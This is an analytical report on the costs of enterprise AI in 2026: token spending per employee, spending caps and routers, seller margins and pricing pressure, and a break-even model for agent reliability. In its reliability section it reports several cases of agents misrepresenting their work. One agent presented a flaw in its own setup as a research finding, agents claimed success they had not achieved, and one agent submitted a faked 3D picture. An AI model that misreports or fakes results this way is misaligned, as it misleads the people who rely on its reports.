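| Top 10% of Ramp customers, per employee | $7,300 |
| Uber's cap, per employee and agent | $18,000 |
| Top 1% of Ramp customers, per employee | $90,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, October 2026, at list prices | about $600,000 |

The top 1% of companies were spending $7,500 per employee per month on AI, or $90,000 a year. Several newspapers and websites reported that figure in June as what companies were spending. The median company on Ramp spent less per employee in a year than many engineers' AI use costs in a day.

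OpenAI's researchers are even further from the typical user. The last row of the table is a daily figure multiplied by 250 working days. In late March 2026 the median researcher used $14 of AI a day, according to Tunguz, an investor who read the number off OpenAI's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the median at more than $600 a day by mid-August, and the top tenth of researchers at over $7,000. The median for October was $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), which cites the company's November update. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives $23,000 a day as the upper end.

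These amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its models, so its researchers use tokens much more freely than a customer's employees would. The figures are more useful as a sign of how much AI a skilled person can find uses for when someone else pays. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the average day's peak.

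Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects light users to become mainstream users as they come to rely on the tools, and model prices to rise as sellers try to make a profit. Gartner gives no dollar figures, but an employee who costs $60 an hour costs roughly $120,000 a year, which is 40 times the $3,000 a year at the upper end for a typical Claude Code developer. Spending per developer would have to grow more than sixfold a year to close that gap in two years. Some companies have seen faster growth. One start-up with seven developers told Gergely that its monthly spending per developer had risen from about $200 to $3,000 in six months. But most companies would have to abandon their current limits to spend that much, so the forecast looks more plausible for the heaviest users than for the average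 developer.

### Unaffordable, or worth buying more of

A rising bill doesn't by itself mean that AI costs too much, because when a useful thing becomes cheaper, people often buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In *CFOs are hitting a 'cost wall' on AI* (Estrada, 2026), Lan Guan of the consulting firm Accenture applies the idea to tokens, saying that as AI gets cheaper, employees use it more often and tend to pick the most expensive model.

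Whether the extra use is worth paying for depends on what it produces. The founder with the caching mistake told Gergely that he wasn't worried about spending $2,000 a month per engineer, or $24,000 a year, because engineers cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year in cash pay. For an engineer paid $300,000, the middle of that range, the tokens are worth their cost if they raise the value of the engineer's work by at least 8%. At $5,000 a month, which the founder also thought acceptable, the increase would have to be 20%. For an engineer who uses $500 of tokens a day, as some did at another company in Gergely's survey, it would have to be about 40%.

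Some companies think AI is easily worth what they spend on it. A manager at a healthcare company of about 500 people said that its traffic was growing more than tenfold a year and the same team had kept everything running, so the company wanted developers to spend more on AI. Uber told investors it would hire more slowly than planned because of the benefits of AI. OpenAI asked 101 of its people how many colleagues they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of the team. The question was hypothetical and the respondents build the product, but their answers suggest that they value the agents highly.

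Other companies cannot find the benefit. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was "very hard to draw a line" from the company's AI statistics to more useful features for customers. At the company where some developers used $500 a day, an engineer thought productivity had risen, but agents now wrote code faster than people could review it, so code the company had already paid for had to wait. Only 23% of the executives in an Accenture survey reported lasting value from AI across their organisation.

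The leaderboards also show why usage is a poor measure of value. Meta's employees used huge numbers of tokens partly because the company rewarded them for it, and those tokens would have been a waste at almost any price. SemiAnalysis blames the trouble at Meta and Uber on bad incentives and loose management, and says the companies it spoke to were still increasing their spending.

A company that caps AI spending usually doubts the value of its heaviest use, but may still be pleased with the rest. Uber's limit of $18,000 a year is at least six times what a typical developer spends on Claude Code. The clearest case of a company refusing to pay at all is a games studio of about 5,000 people in Gergely's survey, which had not introduced Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too much. A lower price for the same ability would make a real difference to that studio, but might only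 lead to more use at a company whose engineers already use $500 worth of AI a day.

### How buyers control the bill

About half the companies in Gergely's survey had decided not to hold spending down. They feared cutting a useful tool before they knew what it was worth, so they let use grow and began to measure its effects. The other half used some mix of limits and cheaper models.

Spending limits are the simplest method, but companies disagree on where to set them. Among the companies SemiAnalysis spoke to, a large American aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month per person, which some heavy users spent in four days. One of the world's largest drug companies allowed $500, or $1,000 in special cases. The software company Workday and the payments company Stripe allowed about $2,000. A cybersecurity company gave junior staff $800 and senior staff between $1,600 and $4,000. One of the three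 largest American airlines instead tied token spending to expected revenue. A project expected to bring in $10 million might get a budget of $1 million, and the team decides how much of that to spend on AI.

A cap limits the waste but also stops useful work once an employee reaches it. A Chinese report on the cutbacks, 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, describes companies that reject caps for this reason. Databricks, a data-software company, sets no limit for its own engineers, although it sells other companies a program, called a "gateway", that monitors and limits employees' use of AI. Some employees respond to caps by looking for AI that is not billed by the token. At a Dutch consumer-health company, they draft ideas in a Microsoft chatbot included with their office software and save the models billed by the token for the final work.

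Changing the default model disrupts work less, because anyone who needs the expensive model can still choose it. One software company of about 2,000 people told Gergely that this had cut its costs by 30%. A large travel company switched its default from Anthropic's Opus to the cheaper Sonnet. Many employees had never chosen a model carefully. At a finance company, developers picked the most expensive one without realising that it was only a few per cent better and would use up their budgets almost at once.

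A router is a program that makes the choice automatically. It estimates how difficult or important each request is and sends it to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Estrada reports that Accenture's router can cut costs to roughly one-sixth of what the firm would pay using only top models, and that Accenture thinks only 10–20% of a company's tasks need a model at or near the frontier. If all tasks use the same number of tokens, those figures are consistent only toward the low end of the 10–20% range. With 10% of tasks going to a frontier model, the rest must cost about 7% of the frontier price on average to reach one-sixth. If 20% go to the frontier at full price, those tasks alone cost more than one-sixth of the original bill. Blake reports that AT&T's routing reduced the cost of advanced tasks by up to 56%, and that the company wants open-weight models to handle 60–70% of its work,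 up from 40%.

Companies supplied all of these savings figures themselves, and none includes the cost of mistakes. If a router sends a hard task to a weak model, the company may have to pay for a second attempt or have an employee correct the result. One online retailer in Gergely's survey bans anything weaker than Opus 4.7 for coding, because a small error that reaches customers can take hours to fix. Its policy makes sense if an hour of an engineer's time costs more than a cheaper model saves on tokens.

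Buyers can also use fewer tokens per task. Gartner recommends breaking work into smaller tasks and giving the agent only the information it needs. If the work in the 50-step example can be split into five separate ten-step jobs, each starting again from 20,000 tokens, the agent reads 290,000 tokens per job. That is 1.45 million in total instead of 3.45 million, a saving of 58% before any discount for caching. The saving is smaller if later jobs depend on what happened in earlier ones, because someone has to write a summary and the agent has to read it.

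To find out whether any of this works, a company has to compare its spending with the work completed, not the tokens used. For software, a convenient unit is the merged pull request. Suppose a team spends $6,000 a month on an expensive model and merges 60 changes, at $100 each. It then moves to a model that costs half as much to run but merges only 20 changes. Its bill falls to $3,000, so the move looks like a success, but each change now costs $150. A director at a large technology company used the same measure to criticise a more expensive setting for Claude. The setting had sharply raised the cost per pull request because engineers left it on for trivial work.

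Engineers can game this measure by splitting one change into three, much as Meta's employees could climb a leaderboard by wasting tokens. A merged change may do nothing for customers, which was Macdonald's complaint. The measure also leaves out the hours people spend reviewing the code. The software company that saved 30% compares its monthly spending with several results at once, and looks for the cause when spending rises but the results do not improve.

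## Whether AI companies can keep their prices low

A company can limit how many tokens its employees use, but the seller sets the price per token. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in the third quarter of 2026. If they are selling AI for less than it costs them, they may have to raise prices, and premise A3, that sellers can sustain their prices, would then be false.

### How a seller can profit on each request and still lose money

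Whether an AI company's prices cover its costs depends on which costs are included. The marginal cost is what the company spends to answer one more request, mainly on chip time and electricity. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after all the costs of serving customers, including the cost of chips that sit idle at night. The operating result also subtracts the costs of research, training new models, salaries and marketing.

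Suppose a firm answers a billion requests a year and charges 10 cents for each. Each additional request costs it 4 cents, and its other serving costs average another cent per request. It also spends $60 million on training its next model and $30 million on staff and marketing. The table shows its accounts in millions of dollars, now and if sales double.

| | This year | Sales double | Sales and training double |
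|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Serving customers | −50 | −100 | −100 |
| Training | −60 | −60 | −120 |
| Staff and marketing | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Operating result | −40 | +10 | −50 |

This year the firm makes 6 cents on every extra request and has a gross margin of 50%, yet it loses $40 million. It could reduce that loss by raising its price, but also by finding more customers or spending less on training. A firm that spent 12 cents answering a request it sold for 10 cents would be much worse off, because every extra sale would add to its loss.

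Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of leaked and published figures, puts its gross margin at 40% and its training costs at $4.1 billion. On those numbers, Anthropic made about $1.8 billion from serving customers before training costs, and spent more than twice that on training.

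### The argument that investors pay part of the bill

The strongest argument that AI prices are subsidized is that developers must keep training new models to stay in business. The price of an ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, so a developer that stops training will soon be selling something its competitors sell for much less. A price that doesn't cover this regular training cost is too low, even if it more than covers the cost of answering each request. Investors make up the difference for now, but they will eventually want a return.

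Gartner's forecast that AI coding will cost more than a developer's salary relies partly on this reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* blames higher charges on investors who are tired of putting money into AI companies. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that going public will force Anthropic to choose between innovating, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results for shareholders. It advises customers to resist long contracts. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, the technology writer Ed Zitron attributed Anthropic's projected operating profit to favourable accounting of its computing costs.

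Anthropic's plans give the argument some support. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its gross margin would rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028. A request that costs 50 cents to serve would sell for $1 at the lower margin and $2.17 at the higher one.

But Anthropic could reach the same margin without raising its price if the cost of serving the request fell to 23 cents. If better algorithms and chips together cut costs 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six months. Anthropic would have to keep all of the saving, though, and competition usually forces sellers to pass some of it on to customers.

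Defenders of current prices reply that serving customers is already profitable, and that the losses come from training and expansion. The few available figures support them. Anthropic's gross margin is roughly 50%, meaning that about half of each dollar of sales is left after the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI guesses the same margin for OpenAI's GPT models. Neither figure is firm. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, lists gross margin among five gaps in what investors need to know to value Anthropic. Losing money also doesn't give a company the power to raise prices. If a competitor sells an equally good model at the old price, the company has to cut its spending or find more investors. Its customers would then get new models more slowly, but the price of existing ones need not change.

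### The accounts for the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic published its results when it applied to list its shares. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the main figures from the filing. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises OpenAI's figures, which come from investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. Both companies' adjusted results exclude share-based pay, and Anthropic's also exclude some charges related to employees' charitable donations.

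| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Operating result | +$974m | −$567m | not public | not public |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.2bn | about +$2.5bn | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had forecast a profit of more than $1 billion, which is correct only if the donation charge is excluded.

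Anthropic's accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that it loses money on each request. According to the research firm Sacra, its revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so that spending took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Sacra warns that the ratio is not a gross margin. But the spending includes computing for research and training as well as for customers, so computing for customers alone must have taken less than 58 cents.

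Anthropic has somewhat less room to keep prices low than its revenue suggests. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group. If those shares came to a tenth of all revenue, computing would cost 65 cents of each dollar Anthropic kept. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the gap between the two companies' revenues is smaller than it appears.

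The trend within the year better supports the sceptics' case. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its computing costs. The two ratios imply that computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion in the third quarter while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went on computing. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity.

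To get that capacity, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion of computing payments. The $895 billion alone equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Commitments become costs only as the computing arrives, so they have hardly affected Anthropic's results so far. If its growth stopped, they would be a serious danger to Anthropic, but perhaps less of a danger to its customers, because a company that has to pay for chips anyway has a reason to cut prices until the chips are in full use. Any price above the marginal cost reduces its loss.

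OpenAI fits the subsidy argument much better. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, and its loss rises to $13.5 billion if $2.6 billion of share-based pay is included, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). If Epoch AI's guess of a 50% gross margin is right, OpenAI made $5 billion from serving customers and spent $15.9 billion on everything else. To break even, it would have to more than triple its revenue at the same margin without spending more on research, staff or marketing. Its revenue almost tripled in a year, but its computing costs are also growing threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's computing costs are growing fourfold a year, while its revenue grew twelvefold.

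### From flat subscriptions to metered billing

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, has made the clearest admission of a subsidy. It sells Copilot, a coding assistant that began as autocomplete and now includes agents. In *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*, GitHub (2026) explained that a user could pay the same amount for a quick question as for an agent session lasting several hours. GitHub said it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" (the cost of running the model) and could no longer sustain this.

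Copilot began charging for tokens on 1 June 2026. Subscriptions still cost $19 a month per user for businesses and $39 for large enterprises, but each now buys a fixed amount of credit. Copilot deducts the price of the tokens each request uses, at the model's published rate. When the credit runs out, the employer pays for more or stops the work. Before the change, users who reached their limit could continue with a cheaper model. Autocomplete remains free.

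Developers who often run long jobs on an expensive model pay extra. The 50-step coding job, which reads 3.45 million tokens and writes 25,000, costs about $5.76 at GPT-6 Astra's list prices, even with a discount for repeated text. A $19 allowance therefore covers three such jobs a month. A developer who runs two every working day uses about $230 of tokens a month, 12 times the subscription price. The same work on GPT-5.6 Luna costs less than $5, which the allowance covers. A colleague who uses only autocomplete pays nothing extra.

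Tom's Hardware collected complaints from users whose bills were about to rise, in some cases a hundredfold. On a $10 individual plan, that would mean $1,000 a month, enough for about nine of these Astra jobs every working day. Someone who keeps several agents running could use that much, but people with bills that large are the most likely to complain in public.

GitHub made the start easier for businesses by giving them extra credit from June to August. According to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026), the monthly credit then fell from $30 to $19 on the business plan and from $70 to $39 on the enterprise plan. Few businesses seem to have left because of the new system. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the number of business users was still growing and that Copilot revenue had risen by more than 60% in a quarter, although metering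 covered only the last month of that quarter.

Microsoft intends to charge for usage in its other products too. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April that any product it sells per user "will become a per-user and usage business" (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). GitHub's experience confirms that flat subscriptions subsidised heavy users of agents. But GitHub now charges the list prices that other buyers were already paying, so its experience doesn't show that tokens were too cheap. Customers on metered billing also benefit directly when those prices fall.

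### What pushes prices up

A shortage of computing power could raise prices even if every seller were profitable. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how close the shortage is. It calculates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The calculation assumes that speed depends on the slower of two steps, doing the arithmetic or moving data from memory, and is adjusted to fit 111 measured runs. The chips in place at the end of 2025 could generate about 6 billion tokens a second for requests of 25,000 tokens, a length typical of coding agents.

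Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second by assuming that every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as people at Apple and Meta do. Demand seemed to be growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply within five months to just over three years. Epoch AI expected tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models.

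Capacity for running agents grew faster by Epoch AI's newer index, 4.6-fold in a year, but demand grew more than twice as much. However, if better algorithms also let the same chips do three times as much work of a given quality, the world's capacity for that work grows about 14-fold. The comparison is rough, because the demand figure mixes models of every size and cheaper AI creates new demand, but it suggests that a shortage could raise the price of the best models while older abilities keep getting cheaper.

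AI computing capacity showed signs of shortage throughout 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies were due to invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still could not meet demand. The Decoder reported that Nadella expected capacity to stay tight until at least the end of 2026. Companies can't add capacity quickly because the largest data centres take about two years to build. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components has grown to 63%, and Microsoft blamed higher component prices for part of its spending.

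Buyers who need the best model have few sellers to choose from. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. When two or three companies hold most of a market, each can raise its price with less risk of losing customers, especially if its competitors lack the chips to serve them.

### What holds prices down

Open-weight models limit how much a closed model's developer can charge for anything but its newest abilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that they have lagged the best closed models by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The lag can be longer for a particular model. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August. It cost $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's newer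 GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. A business satisfied with the previous summer's best model could therefore use Kimi K2.6 for much less than the price of GPT-5.5.

Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of companies have already downloaded, so businesses would still be protected from higher prices for existing abilities if Moonshot failed. Protection from higher prices for new abilities is less secure because it depends on Moonshot's future. Epoch AI believes Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to the cost of running it, which leaves little to pay for training the next model. If Chinese developers ran out of money or stopped publishing their best models, OpenAI and Anthropic could charge a premium for new abilities for longer.

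Switching between closed models is also getting easier. The number of Microsoft customers building with models from several developers grew fivefold in the first seven months of 2026. Microsoft's system keeps a product's instructions and memory separate from the model, and Nadella told investors that in this system "every model is substitutable". Microsoft sells more than 11,000 models, so it benefits from easier switching, but it also uses the system itself. In Excel, one of its own small models does the most common tasks about as well as GPT-5.6 at a much lower cost.

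Competition was still lowering prices in the third quarter, despite the shortage. Discounts for particular customers and price cuts that came with new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or 3.5% of its revenue, while it was paying extra for computing. According to Dina's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI won back business customers partly through aggressive price cuts.

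### How to recognise a price rise

The clearest sign that premise A3 had failed would be a rise in the fixed-ability price. An expensive new model wouldn't count unless its developer also withdrew the older one and nobody else sold a model as good as the one withdrawn. The prices of open-weight models would help identify the cause. If many sellers of the same open-weight model raised their prices together, the likely reason would be a shortage of computing power. If only closed models became more expensive, their developers would probably be using their market power.

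Sellers can also raise prices without changing the price list, for example by including less in a subscription. When GitHub's extra credit ended in September, the subscription price per dollar of included use rose 58% on the business plan and 79% on the enterprise plan. This was the end of a discount, since GitHub had announced the end date in advance, but a permanent cut would affect customers' bills in the same way.

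Revenue per token rose in the third quarter at Foundry, the Microsoft service through which businesses build on AI models, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Microsoft may have charged more for the same models, or its customers may have moved to better ones. A buyer can check whether prices rose by running the same job on the same model every few months and comparing the bills.

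## How reliable AI must be before it saves money

Premise A4 is that AI gets its work right often enough to save money even after the cost of checking and repair. The success rate this requires depends on the job. An agent that fails half the time can be worth using if a person can spot each failure in a minute, while one that fails once in fifty jobs can lose money if the failures are expensive and nobody spots them.

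### The four parts of reliability

Reliability depends on how often a system is right, how consistent it is over repeated tries, how bad its errors are and how easily people notice them. Benchmarks usually report only an average success rate, which can be high even when the system does badly on the other three.

Suppose a company tests two AI systems on the same 1,000 supplier invoices, and each enters 950 correctly. The first gets the same 50 wrong every time, all of them handwritten, so the company can give handwritten invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to AI. The second gets a different 50 wrong each time, so the company can't predict which invoices need a clerk, although it could run the system twice and check the invoices where the answers differ.

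Systems that all score 95% can also make different kinds of errors. Filing printer paper under travel does little harm, but paying the wrong supplier can cost thousands. When a system can't read an invoice, leaving a field blank is safer than filling in a plausible amount, because a clerk sees the blank immediately but may not find the wrong amount before the annual audit.

Errors become harder to notice as the obvious ones disappear. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A manager who can't describe the likely errors will find it hard to tell employees what to look for.

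### The break-even rule

Suppose a person can do a job for $200. The company lets an agent try first, which costs $5 in tokens, and an employee spends $50 worth of time checking the result. If the result is wrong, the person does the job after all. Call the person's cost h, the agent's cost c, the cost of checking v and the agent's success rate p. The average cost of a job is then

c + v + (1 − p) × h

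This is less than h, the cost of not using AI, when

p > (c + v) / h

In the example, the break-even success rate is 55/200, or 27.5%, so an agent that fails at seven jobs in ten still saves a little money. If it succeeds at eight in ten, the average job costs $95, a saving of $105.

| Change to the example | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Tokens cost $0.50 instead of $5 | 25.25% |
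| Checking costs $10 instead of $50 | 7.5% |
| Checking costs $150 instead of $50 | 77.5% |
| The person's work costs $1,000 instead of $200 | 5.5% |

The cost of checking AI's work matters much more than the price of tokens, except in small jobs. If a person can do a job for $4, a $5 AI attempt can never save money. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2".

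The company could also run the agent again after a failure instead of handing the job to a person. Each attempt costs c + v, and it takes 1/p attempts on average to get a good result, so the cost per accepted task is (c + v) / p. The break-even rate is the same, but at 80% success the job costs about $69 instead of $95. This assumes that a failure doesn't make the next attempt less likely to succeed. If the agent always fails at a particular job, the company pays for every attempt without getting a good result.

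If an employee can repair failed work for less than the cost of starting again, the agent can succeed less often and still save the company money. In the example, even an agent that never produces an acceptable result saves money if the average repair costs less than $145.

### Errors that get past the check

The rule assumes that the employee finds every error. Suppose that 2% of jobs contain an error that nobody notices, and that each such error eventually costs the company $10,000. That adds an average of $200 to the cost of every job, as much as the person would have charged to do it. Even if the AI made no other errors, it would save only $145 per job, so no success rate can make up for this loss.

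People make mistakes too, so the savings depend on how many more the AI makes. If the person would have made the same $10,000 mistake in 1% of jobs, their work really costs $300 per job. An agent with an 80% success rate costs $95 plus $200, or $295, which saves $5.

Better checking can pay for itself. If the company spends $100 on checking instead of $50 and cuts unnoticed errors from 2% to 0.5%, the average loss from them falls from $200 to $50. The agent then needs a success rate of 77.5% to break even with a person who makes no such errors, which is demanding but possible.

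A company often doesn't know how many errors it is missing. If 2% of its finished jobs contain a hidden error and it re-examines 100 of them, there is a 13% chance that it will find none. It would need to re-examine about 150 jobs to reduce that chance to 5%. The re-examination also has to be more thorough than the original check.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error of this sort in an experiment at Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the final report would have seen an interesting result and no sign that the set-up was at fault.

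An agent's own account of its success is weak evidence too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested whether agents could invent a method for training AI models that worked as well as one human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

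### Long jobs and the repair of errors

Even a small chance of error at each step makes a long job much more likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of finishing a 50-step job correctly is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%. For 200 steps, it is about 13%. To finish 50 steps correctly 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

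But agents can fix their mistakes, as a coding agent does when its program returns an error message. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 50 steps correctly rises to 95%. If it repairs only half, the chance is 78%.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index began in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and its Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

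The July tests paired each agent with a critic, a second agent that plays a demanding client. The critic opens the files, compares them with the client's instructions and sends the work back for repair until it finds no more problems or the budget runs out. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, reports that the Center credits the critic with turning extra spending into better work. But the tests introduced newer models and a better procedure at the same time, so the critic's share of the improvement is unknown.

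AI models can miss errors when they check other models' work. When the Center tried AI judges in place of human ones, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D object, which could be discovered only by opening the model file and inspecting the shape. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Agents are therefore most likely to fix errors that show up in an outside check, such as a failed test or a total that doesn't match the bank balance. Many errors will remain where the only check is another model's opinion.

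The freelance projects were worth more than $144,000, or about $600 each. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount, it would have to succeed on 25% of projects to break even, assuming checking were free. At its actual success rate of 15.8%, each attempt would have to cost less than $95 to save money. A company would probably lose money by handing over every project, but it would save a great deal if it knew which sixth of them Fable 5 could do and handed over only those.

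### How success falls as jobs get longer

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before agents start to fail at it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, sees which tasks an agent completes, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert eight hours, though the agent may finish much sooner.

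The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and can be much shorter. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and makes errors at a constant rate, as in the 50-step example. Its success rate would then reach 80% only on jobs of up to 2.6 hours, 95% on jobs of up to 36 minutes and 99% on jobs of up to 7 minutes. METR's fitted curves may not follow this pattern exactly, but the headline figure, usually the 50% horizon, is a poor guide to which jobs an agent can do almost without fail. A company that breaks even at a 27.5% success rate can give agents jobs beyond their 50% horizon, while one that breaks even at 77.5% has to stay close to the 80% horizon.

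Both horizons have grown quickly. METR's first set of tasks gave a 50% horizon that doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold a year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, with a slowdown expected in 2026 or 2027. METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), concluded that abilities useful in AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

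Very long tasks are hard to time because few people are free to do them for a test. According to METR (2026), only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times in January, and the rest relied on estimates. Agents can also now do most of the tasks, so the results depend more on how the researchers fit the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At tenfold growth a year, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress, so the mistake casts little doubt on the trend.

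A bigger problem for businesses is that, outside programming, the time a job takes a person may not predict how hard it is for AI. 新智元 reports that this link did not hold on the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent may complete a 20-hour data analysis and fail at a two-hour drawing.

### Work that nearly meets the standard

Epoch AI's tests on its own work were unusually close to the decision an employer has to make. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and study design. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Staff graded the work against the standard they expect of colleagues.

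Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues stress that this still means failing the task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

The November round included newer models, but none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Hong found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, so whether AI can do that job depends on which standard the employer needs.

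Under the break-even rule, p was zero at the employee standard, so any saving has to come from cheap repairs. An 82% result may need ten minutes of editing, or it may be worthless because its basic method is flawed. An employee who gave the same models feedback along the way might get better results than the test shows, but the employee's time would add to the cost.

AI is already reliable enough for one task, making basic charts. Epoch removed that task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. A person can check a simple chart in a minute or two, so the success rate didn't have to be very high.

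### One average for very different jobs

OpenAI's figures come from everyday use by its own researchers. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% is an average, and success rates varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

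Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours at $150 an hour, so h is $450, and an AI attempt uses $20 of tokens. The table gives the longest check that still lets the company break even at each of these rates.

| Type of task | Success rate | Longest check that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training | 79% | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| All research tasks, October | 46% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 37 minutes |
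| All research tasks, March | 23% | 33 minutes |

Even a success rate of 25% can save money if an engineer needs only half an hour to tell good code from bad. Automatic tests might make that possible, but complicated code can take longer to check. Savings also depend on how much AI the agents use, and OpenAI's researchers use a lot. If an attempt cost $200, the average task would save money only if checking took three minutes or less, and inference code would lose money even without a check.

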